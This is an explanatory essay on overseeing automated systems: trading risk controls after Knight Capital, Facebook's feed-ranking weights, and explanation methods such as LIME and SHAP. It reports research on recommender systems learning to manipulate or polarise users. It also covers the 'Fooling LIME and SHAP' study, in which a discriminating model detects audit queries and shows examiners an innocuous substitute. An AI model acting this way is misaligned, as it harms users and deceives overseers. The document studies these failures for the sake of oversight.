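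The broker must have direct and exclusive control over its financial limits, so that customers cannot switch them off. It must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and according to the SEC he did not notice the difference.

With a working limit, an overseer knows the most a program can do before it is stopped. But the rule calls for "appropriate" thresholds without giving dollar figures, which makes sense because a $50 million loss that one firm could absorb would ruin another. An inspector therefore has to judge whether the firm chose a sensible number.

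The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, lists ways firms still fall short of the rule, but does not count how many firms had each failing. Some firms set limits that made no sense for their business or could not document why a limit was reasonable. Others raised limits during the day without a proper procedure for approving the change and restoring the old limit. Some exempted certain types of order, or relied on several separate controls without considering the total. Some let an exchange set their limits. FINRA recommends testing whether orders that cross the threshold are blocked, and having staff record their reasons for releasing an order held by a softer control.

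### Tests, self-assessments and kill switches

The European Union added more detailed duties in January 2018, when its revised law on financial markets, MiFID II, took effect. Article 17 requires firms that trade by algorithm to test and monitor their systems and to tell their regulator that they trade this way. The regulator may ask them to describe their strategies, limits and tests. A technical standard called RTS 6 sets out the steps firms must take.

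A firm first checks that its program communicates properly with the exchange's systems. It also tests the program away from the live market, including under stressed conditions. When the firm first uses the program live, it must do so cautiously, with preset caps on, for example, the number of orders and securities traded. Once a year the firm assesses its algorithms and controls, which includes testing whether its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the past six months. Its risk staff write a report on the assessment, internal auditors check it and senior management approves it.

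RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at every exchange it uses. The switch can't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have had to get rid of whatever it had bought before someone pressed it. Someone also has to decide to press it, and Knight's engineers had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Another RTS 6 control addresses Knight's problem more directly by disabling a program after it has repeated the same strategy a set number of times. The program stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

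Testing shows how a program behaved under the conditions the firm thought to test. Knight's new code would probably have passed, since it worked on all seven servers that had it. People assessing their own firm may also ask too little. In 2011 Knight's staff concluded that the firm complied with the market access rule. They had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Three months after the rule took effect, another Knight system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not look for similar ones.

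Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and in 2025 its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of ten firms that trade with their own money. According to Mondaq's *FCA Findings Following UK Review Of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, all ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but several had self-assessments that lacked detail, relied on outdated policies or did not link their conclusions to evidence. Some compliance staff lacked the expertise to challenge the traders, and some firms tested their programs under too narrow a range of market conditions. These faults are similar to those the SEC had found at Knight more than a decade earlier, though none of the ten firms had a comparable accident.

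The FCA gave each firm feedback and asked some to attest to future improvements, but created no new duties. A consultation described in National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions* would remove short-selling flags from the records that RTS 6 requires, but would not change the standard's tests or kill switch.

### Labels and a shared record

Limits and tests operate inside a firm, but an outside investigator who sees a suspicious burst of orders needs to know where they came from. A large firm may run hundreds of programs. In 2013 Germany passed a law on high-frequency trading that required traders to label orders produced by an algorithm and identify the algorithm. The EU adopted a similar requirement in 2018. Its transaction reports identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and, separately, the one that carried it out. If one program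 decides to sell a million shares and another splits the sale into small orders, an investigator can tell the two apart.

The labels let a regulator sort a firm's trades by program and see which programs traded with one another. But the firm assigns each label, and the label identifies a program without describing its strategy. Someone also has to decide when a modified program becomes a different algorithm. In *Unknowable Manipulators*, a paper mainly about social networks, Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) judged that labelling had helped regulators understand how market participants interact but had not yet been shown to prevent manipulation.

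The US built a much larger record. After the Flash Crash, the SEC's staff had to piece together data from many separate sources, and in 2012 the commission ordered the exchanges and FINRA to create a Consolidated Audit Trail. Exchanges began reporting to it in 2018 and brokers in 2020. They report what happens to each order, including its arrival, any transfer to another firm, any change or cancellation, and any trade. They use synchronised clocks to time these events, and a central processor links them into a single history. In a failure like Knight's, which involved 212 customer orders, an investigator could trace each order to the trades it produced.

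This provides much of the shared record, with synchronized timestamps, that investigators lacked in 2010. But it covers only shares and share options, so it would omit the E-Mini futures contract, where the Flash Crash began. The record also arrives too late to stop a crash in progress. *Declawing The CAT* (Katten, 2025) describes relief that lets the processor supply the finished links as late as the fifth trading day after the trade, unless regulators ask for an interim version. The relief also lets it delete data after five years instead of six.

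The SEC granted that relief largely because of the cost. In 2016 it expected running the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year. Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life* puts the figure for 2025 at over $248 million and the reduced budget for 2026 at about $156 million. A federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement in July 2025, and in April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether the system was needed at all.

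The SEC decided to keep the consolidated audit trail (CAT), and on 20 November 2026 it proposed to take direct control of the system and fund it with money from Congress (SEC, 2026). Brokers would report substantially the same information as now, which no longer includes customers' personal details. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the 29 exchanges and other bodies that own the system had made it hard to run, and that current reporting duties continue while the proposal is pending. In Britain, the transaction reports that carry algorithm labels will shrink from 65 fields to 52 in April 2028, according to National Law Review's *FCA Finalises Overhaul of UK Transaction Reporting* (2026).

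### The fight over source code

In November 2015 the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, proposed Regulation AT, short for automated trading. Much of the proposal concerned limits and tests like those described above. The controversial part would have required many trading firms to keep an archive of their source code, the instructions that programmers write, and let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect it on request. Officials would not have needed a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can contest.

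Timothy Massad, then the CFTC's chair, and other supporters argued that regulators needed the code to reconstruct what an automated system had done. Programs change often, and a firm that doesn't keep old versions may not be able to show which one it was running on the day of an accident.

Trading firms objected that the code contained their strategies and was among their most valuable property. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner, argued that the owners should keep the legal protection of a subpoena, and warned that hackers might steal code from the government. In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that would require officials to get either a subpoena or a "special call" approved by the commissioners. Giancarlo thought the special call still bypassed the protection of a subpoena. He became chair in 2017. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposed regulation and instead adopted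 broad principles that require exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading, apply limits to incoming orders and report serious incidents.

Knight's accident suggests that the supporters were right about archiving old code but may have expected too much from inspecting code in advance. The SEC's account depends on knowing what engineers changed in 2005, so the archive would have been useful after the accident. An inspector who read the new code in July 2012 would probably have found nothing wrong with it, because the danger came from old code on one server. To find that code, the inspector would have had to check what was installed on each machine.

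Learned models make inspection harder still. Albanie and colleagues point out that access to an algorithm has limited value when nobody can interpret it. The source code may show how the firm trained the model, but the strategy is in a long list of numbers that the training produced.

### Control without explanation

Officials who can't learn much from reading a program may settle for limiting what it does. A cap works even if nobody understands the program, and the firm can test it by sending an order above the limit. It also works before anyone has found the fault, which mattered at Knight, where the search for the fault made things worse. Albanie and colleagues hope that guarantees about behaviour could replace detailed understanding in other fields too. Their example is aircraft autopilots, which designers can keep out of dangerous states by using approximations of how the aircraft moves.

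For a single firm that wants to avoid ruin, it would be hard to find a better argument than Knight's 45 minutes.

The case is weaker for the market as a whole. A trading program operates among other programs that react to it, whereas an aircraft designer can rely on the physics of flight. Each firm also sets its own limits. If 50 firms each have a limit of $100 million, together they can sell $5 billion in the same few minutes without any firm breaching a control or any log showing a problem. Limits can also make a sell-off worse, as the dealers' automatic shutdowns did in the Flash Crash. A kill switch at one firm does not stop the others, so some people later proposed switches that would stop AI trading across a whole market.

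Labels and audit trails reach across firms, but they record who acted and when, not why. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) shows why the reason can matter, using the example of a self-driving car that breaks the speed limit. The car may have the wrong limit in its memory, or it may have calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. Its speed is the same in both cases, but an engineer would need to fix the memory error and might want to keep the ability to speed to avoid a crash.

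Spoofing raises the same difficulty. A label can identify the program that placed and cancelled a thousand orders, and the audit trail can show when each order was placed and cancelled, but neither shows intent. Prosecutors had Navinder Sarao's messages to his programmers as evidence of his intent. If a program has learned by trial and error that placing and cancelling orders is profitable, there may be no such messages.

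## News feeds that learn what to show, 2009 to 2018

Like trading programs, Facebook's news feed moved from rules that people wrote to patterns that software learned. The Facebook executive Chris Cox described ranking the feed in the years after its 2006 launch as "turning knobs". He and a colleague would show people a few more photos or fewer updates from outside apps, often in response to angry emails.

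A formula called EdgeRank replaced the knobs, and Facebook explained its outline in public in 2010. An "edge" was any interaction with a post, such as publishing it, liking it or commenting on it. The Next Web (2011) described three components, which Facebook multiplied together for each edge and then added up:

score = Σ (affinity × weight × time decay)

Affinity was the reader's closeness to the person behind the edge, weight depended on the type of edge, and time decay shrank the result as the edge got older. In an invented example, a close friend posted a photo yesterday (0.8 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.2) and an acquaintance has just commented on it (0.2 × 4 × 1 = 0.8), so the photo scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0.

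Facebook's engineers set the weights by hand and wrote the formula for affinity, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An engineer could explain a post's position from a few numbers. Facebook didn't publish those values, so outsiders couldn't do the same. In 2010, The Daily Beast ran tests to try to work them out.

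### Predictions in place of rules

By August 2013, Facebook had not used the name EdgeRank internally for about two and a half years, according to MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*. A typical user had about 1,500 posts waiting at each visit. For each post, a machine-learning model estimated how likely the user was to like it and how likely they were to hide it. Lars Backstrom, who ran the ranking team, said the model had up to 100,000 weights. Engineers had chosen EdgeRank's weights, but a learned model gets most of its weights from records of past behaviour.

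Facebook (2021) later published a fuller description of the process. A quick model cuts the candidates to about 500. Neural networks then estimate the probability of each possible reaction to each post, and the system combines the estimates:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + …

A final pass adjusts the order, for example to avoid showing several videos in a row. Some weights can be negative, according to congressional testimony published by MIT IDE (2021), so a post ranks lower if the reader is likely to hide it. The code Twitter released in 2023 contains a similar weighted sum.

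Suppose a reader has a 0.20 probability of liking post A and a 0.01 probability of commenting on it, while for post B the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.03. If likes and comments count equally, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.08, so A ranks first. If a comment counts 15 times as much as a like, A scores 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 and B scores 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50, so B ranks first. The posts tie when 0.20 + 0.01w = 0.05 + 0.03w, where w is the weight of a comment, so w = 7.5. At any higher weight, B ranks first even though the reader is only a quarter as likely to like it.

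Engineers can still read the weights, as they could with EdgeRank, but the estimate that post B has a 3% chance of a comment comes from a neural network that combines thousands of signals in ways nobody wrote down. An engineer can check the estimate by collecting all the posts that received it and counting how many drew a comment. That shows whether the model predicts well, but not why this post's estimate was 3%. Facebook's notation also allows a separate set of weights for each reader, since some people prefer to express themselves through likes.

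Facebook's engineers also lost some of their controls. EdgeRank had a weight for photos that they could turn down. Narayanan explains that the newer system has no such weight because the model learns how much each reader responds to photos. Some staff seem to have felt the loss. The Facebook Papers, internal documents that former product manager Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, include a post titled "'Understand This Post's Ranking' — How I Miss Thee!", in which an employee mourns a discontinued tool for explaining a post's position. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list it among the documents they published in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

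### What readers knew about the filter

In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and seven co-authors published a study of 40 Facebook users, 25 of whom had not known before the study that Facebook filtered their feeds. Participants were shown everything their friends had posted alongside the posts that had appeared in their feeds. Some had blamed their friends for the missing posts, and one had concluded that she and a friend were not very close. Participants were most upset to find that the software had left out posts from close friends and family.

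The forty participants were not a random sample, and even a random sample that small would only have placed the true share somewhere between just under half and about three quarters. The mistaken conclusions about friends are more informative, because they show that a hidden filter can mislead people about something other than the news. Most participants were satisfied with their feeds by the end of the study. Two to six months later, satisfaction was similar, and many felt more in control of the site.

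Facebook had its own evidence that ranking suited people. In 2013 it said that users read fewer stories and liked and commented less when posts appeared in chronological order (The Next Web, 2013). A 2018 internal presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" also noted that use fell as soon as Facebook switched ranking off. But its author thought ranking made the overall experience worse, partly because people could collect friends they didn't care about without having to see their posts. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. Tests that count likes and stories read cannot settle that argument, because the ranking system is designed to increase both.

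Facebook did not add a "Why am I seeing this post?" button until 2019. In *Why Am I Seeing This?*, Sethuraman (2019) wrote that this was the first time the company had built information about ranking into the app.

### The emotional contagion experiment

In June 2014 Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published an experiment on whether a feed could affect its readers' moods. For one week in January 2012 they altered the feeds of 689,003 people. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. One group saw fewer positive posts and another fewer negative ones. Each time a targeted post was due to appear, it had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. In control groups, a similar number of posts were left out at random.

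The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in what people wrote. Among those who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, the negative share fell by 0.07 points and the positive share rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation.

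Most of the public anger was about consent. Facebook relied on users' agreement to its data policy, which did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University's ethics board had decided it did not need to review the work, because Facebook had collected the data. The journal that published the study later issued an expression of concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out.

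Other critics doubted the measurement. A program that counts words can treat "not happy" as positive, and someone who sees a gloomy feed may hold back cheerful news out of tact. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a feed can slightly change what people write, but weaker evidence about how they feel. Kramer and his co-authors had anticipated the objection that the effect was tiny, arguing that across all of Facebook it would alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

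### A strategy nobody chose

Kramer's team decided which posts to hold back and why. In 2017 Albanie and colleagues asked what might happen if a feed made such choices without anyone telling it to. They treated the feed as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The program observes a state (what is on the screen, plus an estimate of the reader's state of mind) and acts by showing a post. It receives a reward, such as advertising revenue or time spent on the site, and adjusts its strategy to collect more reward over the long run.

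A system that maximises clicks over the long run can gain by changing what a reader clicks on. For example, a reader might click on 5% of calm posts and 4% of angry ones, but on 8% of angry posts after seeing 20 of them. A system that maximises the next click always shows this reader calm posts and gets 5 clicks from 100 posts. A system that maximises the total can show 100 angry posts instead and get 7.2 clicks, 0.8 from the first 20 posts and 6.4 from the other 80.

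Albanie and colleagues use the example of a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks to explain how such steering could escape notice. The owner can ask customers to buy another drink or put up pictures of people enjoying themselves, and customers will understand why. The owner can also hand out free snacks so salty that everyone gets thirsty, and most customers won't see the connection. Similarly, a feed that earns money from energy drink advertisements might learn to keep a student up at night with posts he can't resist.

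These examples are imaginary, but software had already learned tricks that its designers had not planned. A program trained on an Atari boxing game learned to trap its opponent in a corner and win every time. If a feed learned a similar trick, its operator might see only rising revenue, and the strategy would be hidden in a neural network.

An older case of biased ranking was much easier to investigate. American Airlines built a booking system, SABRE, that ranked the airline's own flights higher. In *Uncovering Algorithms*, Matias quotes the airline's president, Robert Crandall, telling Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for creating the system. In the scenario that Albanie and colleagues describe, even an executive as frank as Crandall would have no deliberate bias to admit.

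The argument shows that manipulation is possible, given plenty of personal data, a capable learning program and quick feedback, but it is much less useful for judging how likely manipulation is. The Atari program could play the same game over and over under fixed rules, whereas readers change, get bored and go elsewhere. Showing people things they like may also be the most profitable strategy.

### Thirty points for a comment

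In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its news feed. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up. Publishers would get less space. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the aim was to improve users' well-being, but the company was also worried about its business because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017.

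Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". Leaked documents contain the points for the first half of 2018, which Metz lists in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* as follows.

| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) gives the same values, except that it puts an event reply at 30. It also describes the points as a way to measure the change's success, which is slightly different from ranking posts. Narayanan infers from the documents that the ranking formula multiplied the predicted probabilities by weights like these. If so, with a weight of 30 for comments, post B in the earlier example outscores post A, 0.95 to 0.50.

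Facebook counted a comment as "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so "You are a complete idiot" would qualify. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.3 for comments between strangers, but this insult would still earn 9 points.

Facebook chose the weights in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post after receiving them. The weights thus partly reflected how well each kind of feedback encouraged people to keep posting. This effect was reasonable for Facebook to study, but it doesn't measure whether the next person to read the comments is better off.

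The change worked by Facebook's own measures, slowing the fall in comments and mostly increasing the number of daily users. But within months, many users said in Facebook's surveys that their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained in an email that divisive posts were doing best, and cited one titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments. A Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain reported that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

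Publishers and parties had reasons to blame Facebook, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate. The documents also call for some caution. A former employee told Newton, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that most are posts and comment threads from the company's internal network. Still, Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion, finding in their own data that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

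BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% and Breitbart's 46% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, but these figures can't separate the effect of ranking from other causes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), which covers 40 US news organisations, provides a better test because the researchers also checked whether publishers had posted less and whether reactions to other kinds of posts had changed.

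### Who learned to manipulate whom

The 2018 change produced behaviour that Facebook had not intended, but people did much of the learning. Publishers and parties tried different posts, saw which ones spread, and made more like them. Albanie and colleagues mention a similar case from the 2016 US election, when website owners discovered by trial and error that fake political stories brought in the most clicks. They take this as a sign of what a simple algorithm could learn. It also shows that a feed can reward manipulation even if its algorithm has not learned a strategy, as long as it predicts reactions well and people write the posts.

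Later research supports the theory more than the prediction. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh trained a program to recommend political posts to simulated users. It learned to polarise them early, because polarised users were easier to please later. Micah Carroll and co-authors (2022) also found that programs trained for long-term engagement shifted simulated users' preferences, and that a penalty for such shifts could prevent this while keeping engagement up. Because researchers decide how easily simulated users change, these studies show that a program will exploit changeable tastes if it can, but not how changeable real people's tastes are.

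Google engineers described in 2019 how they had used reinforcement learning to recommend videos on YouTube. Their tests measured viewing time, which would rise whether the system had found better videos or changed what viewers wanted. Field experiments on political feeds have since measured people's attitudes directly, but they compare ways of ranking posts and don't look inside a program for a hidden strategy.

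Narayanan gives a reason to doubt the more alarming versions of the argument. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. A system whose predictions are wrong so often is unlikely to have a detailed model of anyone's mind. But it can influence a large group without influencing every person in it, and Narayanan thinks recommendation systems are most powerful, and sometimes dangerous, in their effect on large groups.

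Burr and colleagues distinguish influence on a single choice from what they call second-order effects, such as changed beliefs or compulsive use, which may follow from repeated use. A system can get a single click by offering something worthwhile, by nudging, by deceiving or by making the click a condition of going further. Clicks are good evidence of this immediate influence but poor evidence of second-order effects, because they look the same whether a reader has always liked a subject or has learned to like it.

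### Holding back the feedback

Albanie and colleagues looked to financial regulation for remedies but found little encouragement. Market manipulation by people had long been illegal, yet regulators still had no unified approach to manipulation by programs. Feeds could be even harder to regulate, because there is no agreed equivalent of spoofing, which has a legal definition and leaves a trail of cancelled orders.

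One of the financial remedies they mention, a tax on cancelled orders, makes certain kinds of manipulation unprofitable without requiring anyone to understand the program. Their short-term proposal for feeds, a "partial firewall", also avoids the need to interpret the model. It would restrict the information a system receives about how users respond, because a system can't learn to repeat a trick without feedback on whether it worked. They acknowledge that this could also stop the system from learning what readers actually like, and they don't specify which information to hold back.

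Facebook later took a milder approach on its own feed by removing certain reactions from the score. In 2020 it cut the value of the "angry" emoji from 1.5 points to zero and planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. This is weaker than a firewall because the system can still record the reactions and use them to make predictions. A reader who clicks the angry emoji may also write a comment, which still earns points.

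Facebook had been boosting posts that it expected people to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and the company made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was willing to test it, but according to an employee's memo he would not launch it if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions.

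## Methods for explaining a learned model, 2016 onwards

Facebook's engineers could check how accurate their model's predictions were, but they could not tell why a particular post got its estimate. From 2016 onwards, researchers published general methods for explaining individual outputs of almost any learned model. In the best-known methods, a separate program feeds the model many inputs, records the outputs and uses them to explain one decision, without needing access to the model's internals. The result is called a post-hoc explanation, and it is faithful to the extent that it matches what produced the output.

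A hypothetical trading program gives each share a score and buys when the score is above 20. Good news alone raises the score from 0 to 10. A spike in trading volume alone leaves it at 0. Good news and a spike together raise it to 40. The program buys a share that has both, and a risk officer who can't read the model wants to know why.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed explaining a single prediction by fitting a simple model around that case. They called the method LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations.

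LIME makes copies of the case with some features removed, such as words from a text or patches from a picture, and runs the original model on each copy. It then looks for a short weighted sum of the features that comes close to reproducing those outputs, by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a copy, f(z) is the original model's output, g(z) is the output of the weighted sum, and π(z) is a number that gets smaller as the copy gets less like the original. A cap on the number of features keeps the sum readable. The weights in the sum are the explanation.

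The share has four versions, with scores of 40 (news and spike), 10 (news only), 0 (spike only) and 0 (neither). If π halves with each feature removed, the best-fitting sum gives news a weight of 30 and the spike a weight of 20. If π falls to a tenth with each removal, the weights are about 37 and 27. If all four versions count equally, the weights are 25 and 15. The risk officer could get any of these explanations for the same purchase, depending on a setting that has nothing to do with the trading program. None of them would show her that the spike matters only when there is news, because a weighted sum of separate features can't express that.

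Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is far from linear even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the model's outputs on the altered copies of that case, and showing users the result. Models with many features are a further difficulty because LIME has to sample copies at random instead of trying every combination. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting the explanation introduces its own uncertainties.

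LIME can expose serious faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined one that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were labelled "Atheism". On a new set of websites, the model was only 57.3% accurate. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0% on the websites, although it scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%.

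### Shapley values: dividing the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted Lloyd Shapley's formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Their method, SHAP, adds the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's credit.

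| Order | Credit to news | Credit to volume spike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News first | 10 | 30 |
| Volume spike first | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

For n features, the credit of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where S runs over every set of features that doesn't include i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. With two features, it is always one half.

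Lundberg and Lee prove that only this way of dividing the score has all three of the following properties. The credits, added to a starting value, equal the model's output. A missing feature gets no credit. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its credit doesn't fall. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee the first property. In the version that gave news 30 and the spike 20, the fitted sum also includes a constant of about −13, so the share's score comes to 37 instead of the model's 40.

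The program adds nothing for a volume spike without news and 30 points for a spike with news. A risk officer who sees "news 25, volume 15" will probably infer that a spike always adds 15. She may also conclude that without the spike the score would have been 25 and the program would still have bought, when in fact the score would have been 10 and the program would not have bought. If she is worried that someone could fake a burst of trading to trigger a purchase, she will overestimate the danger on days without news and underestimate it by half on days with news. All her conclusions would be right for a program that always added 25 for news and 15 for a spike, which would produce the same explanation for this share.

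The credits given to each input are easy to misread because they look independent of one another. An example for insurance customers, from an international association of insurance supervisors, attributes 40% of the impact on a premium to driving history, 30% to vehicle type and 20% to location. A customer could easily conclude that moving house would affect only the 20% for location. But if the model treats a fast car differently in a city, moving might also change the share attributed to the vehicle.

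SHAP also has to "remove" features from a model that expects a value for each one. In practice it substitutes values from other cases and averages the results, so the credits depend on which cases the user picks for comparison. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, which can produce combinations of values that hardly ever occur, such as a takeover announcement with almost no trading. Twenty features form more than a million possible sets, so the software usually estimates the credits from a sample of them.

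### Counterfactuals: the smallest change

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes explaining a result by describing a small change to the input that would have produced a different one, rather than by dividing the score among the inputs. A typical explanation is that an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. A person can use this without knowing anything about the model. The paper addresses data protection law, but the method works for any model whose inputs someone can vary.

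For the share, one counterfactual is "without the volume spike, the score would have been 10 and the program would not have bought". This is true, and it corrects the mistake a reader could make from the SHAP credits. Another is "without the news, the score would have been 0". Each is incomplete, and a reader who saw only the first might think the news was unimportant. The paper warns about this problem when it discusses discrimination. If changing only an applicant's race changes the decision, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

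Finding the smallest change requires a way to compare different kinds of change, such as £1,000 more income and one more year in a job. Philosophers have debated for decades how to measure closeness between possible worlds and still disagree, so the paper recommends offering several different counterfactuals. The smallest change can also fail to explain anything. In image recognition, the smallest change that flips a model's answer often consists of barely visible alterations to many pixels.

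### Explanations that survive the loss of the model

A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that the map should change if the model does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time or cumulatively through the network, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they trained a new network on pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise over 95% of the shuffled labels without learning anything useful about what the pictures show.

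Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that depended little on what the network had learned, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Simpler maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed with what the network had learned. The maps from the two guided methods had looked convincing partly because they traced the edges of objects, which an ordinary edge detector can do without learning anything.

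*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticized the test because its results depend on the images used. In its experiments, models were trained to name only one of two objects in an image, such as a digit and a shape. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. The 2018 result still shows that an overseer can't judge a map by whether it looks sensible, but it doesn't rule out those methods for every use.

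### Hiding a biased model from its examiners

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) asked whether a dishonest operator could choose what an explanation shows. LIME and SHAP both query a model with altered copies of real cases, and those copies often look unnatural. They trained a detector to tell the real cases from the altered ones. Their system sent real cases to a model that openly discriminated, for example by rating defendants as high-risk because they were black, and sent altered copies to a second model that used only an irrelevant column of data.

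The researchers tested the trick on records of 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. Without the disguise, both LIME and SHAP ranked race as the discriminating model's most important feature for the defendants. With the disguise, LIME generally ranked the irrelevant column first. SHAP was harder to fool completely and still gave race some of the credit in some cases. Work on defences continues, and *SHLIME* (2025) uses the same COMPAS test.

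An overseer who suspects this kind of deception can compare the system's outcomes for real people, as ProPublica did. The comparison would still reveal the pattern, because the system has to discriminate in real cases to be of use to its owner.

### Disagreement and a proof of its limits

Explanations can also conflict when the model was not designed to deceive. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and co-authors compared six explanation methods on tabular data, text and images. The methods often disagreed on which features mattered most and even on whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, more than four in five had encountered such conflicts at work. People mostly resolved them with rules of thumb, such as choosing the method they knew best.

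Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that a large family of methods, including SHAP, can't be relied on to answer some basic questions. These methods are complete, meaning that the credits they assign to input features add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. They are also linear, meaning that the credits for the sum of two models are the sums of the credits for each.

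Suppose the risk officer uses the credits to decide whether slightly more volume would raise a score. Her accuracy can be measured by adding the probability that she says yes when the answer is yes to the probability that she says no when the answer is no. A coin toss gives a total of 1. Bilodeau and co-authors show that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule she applies to the credits can guarantee a higher total.

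In a model whose only input is volume, completeness requires the credit for volume to equal today's output minus the average output. If the output is 20 and the average is 5, the credit is 15. A little more volume could raise the output to 25 or lower it to 10, and the average could still be 5 in either case. The credit of 15 therefore does not show which way the output would move.

This result is about the worst case. If the risk officer knows that the model is a weighted sum, she can tell the direction from the SHAP credits, because each credit is the feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the average. For flexible models, Bilodeau and co-authors suggest defining the question precisely and running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. The risk officer could run the trading program on all four versions of the share, and she would learn more from the scores of 0, 0, 10 and 40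 than from any of the explanations. With hundreds of inputs she couldn't try every combination, so she would first need to know what she was worried about.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad model to test whether explanations would help people notice its fault. They trained it on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change was large, but the students had all taken a course in machine learning, the fault was obvious once highlighted, and no control group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations.

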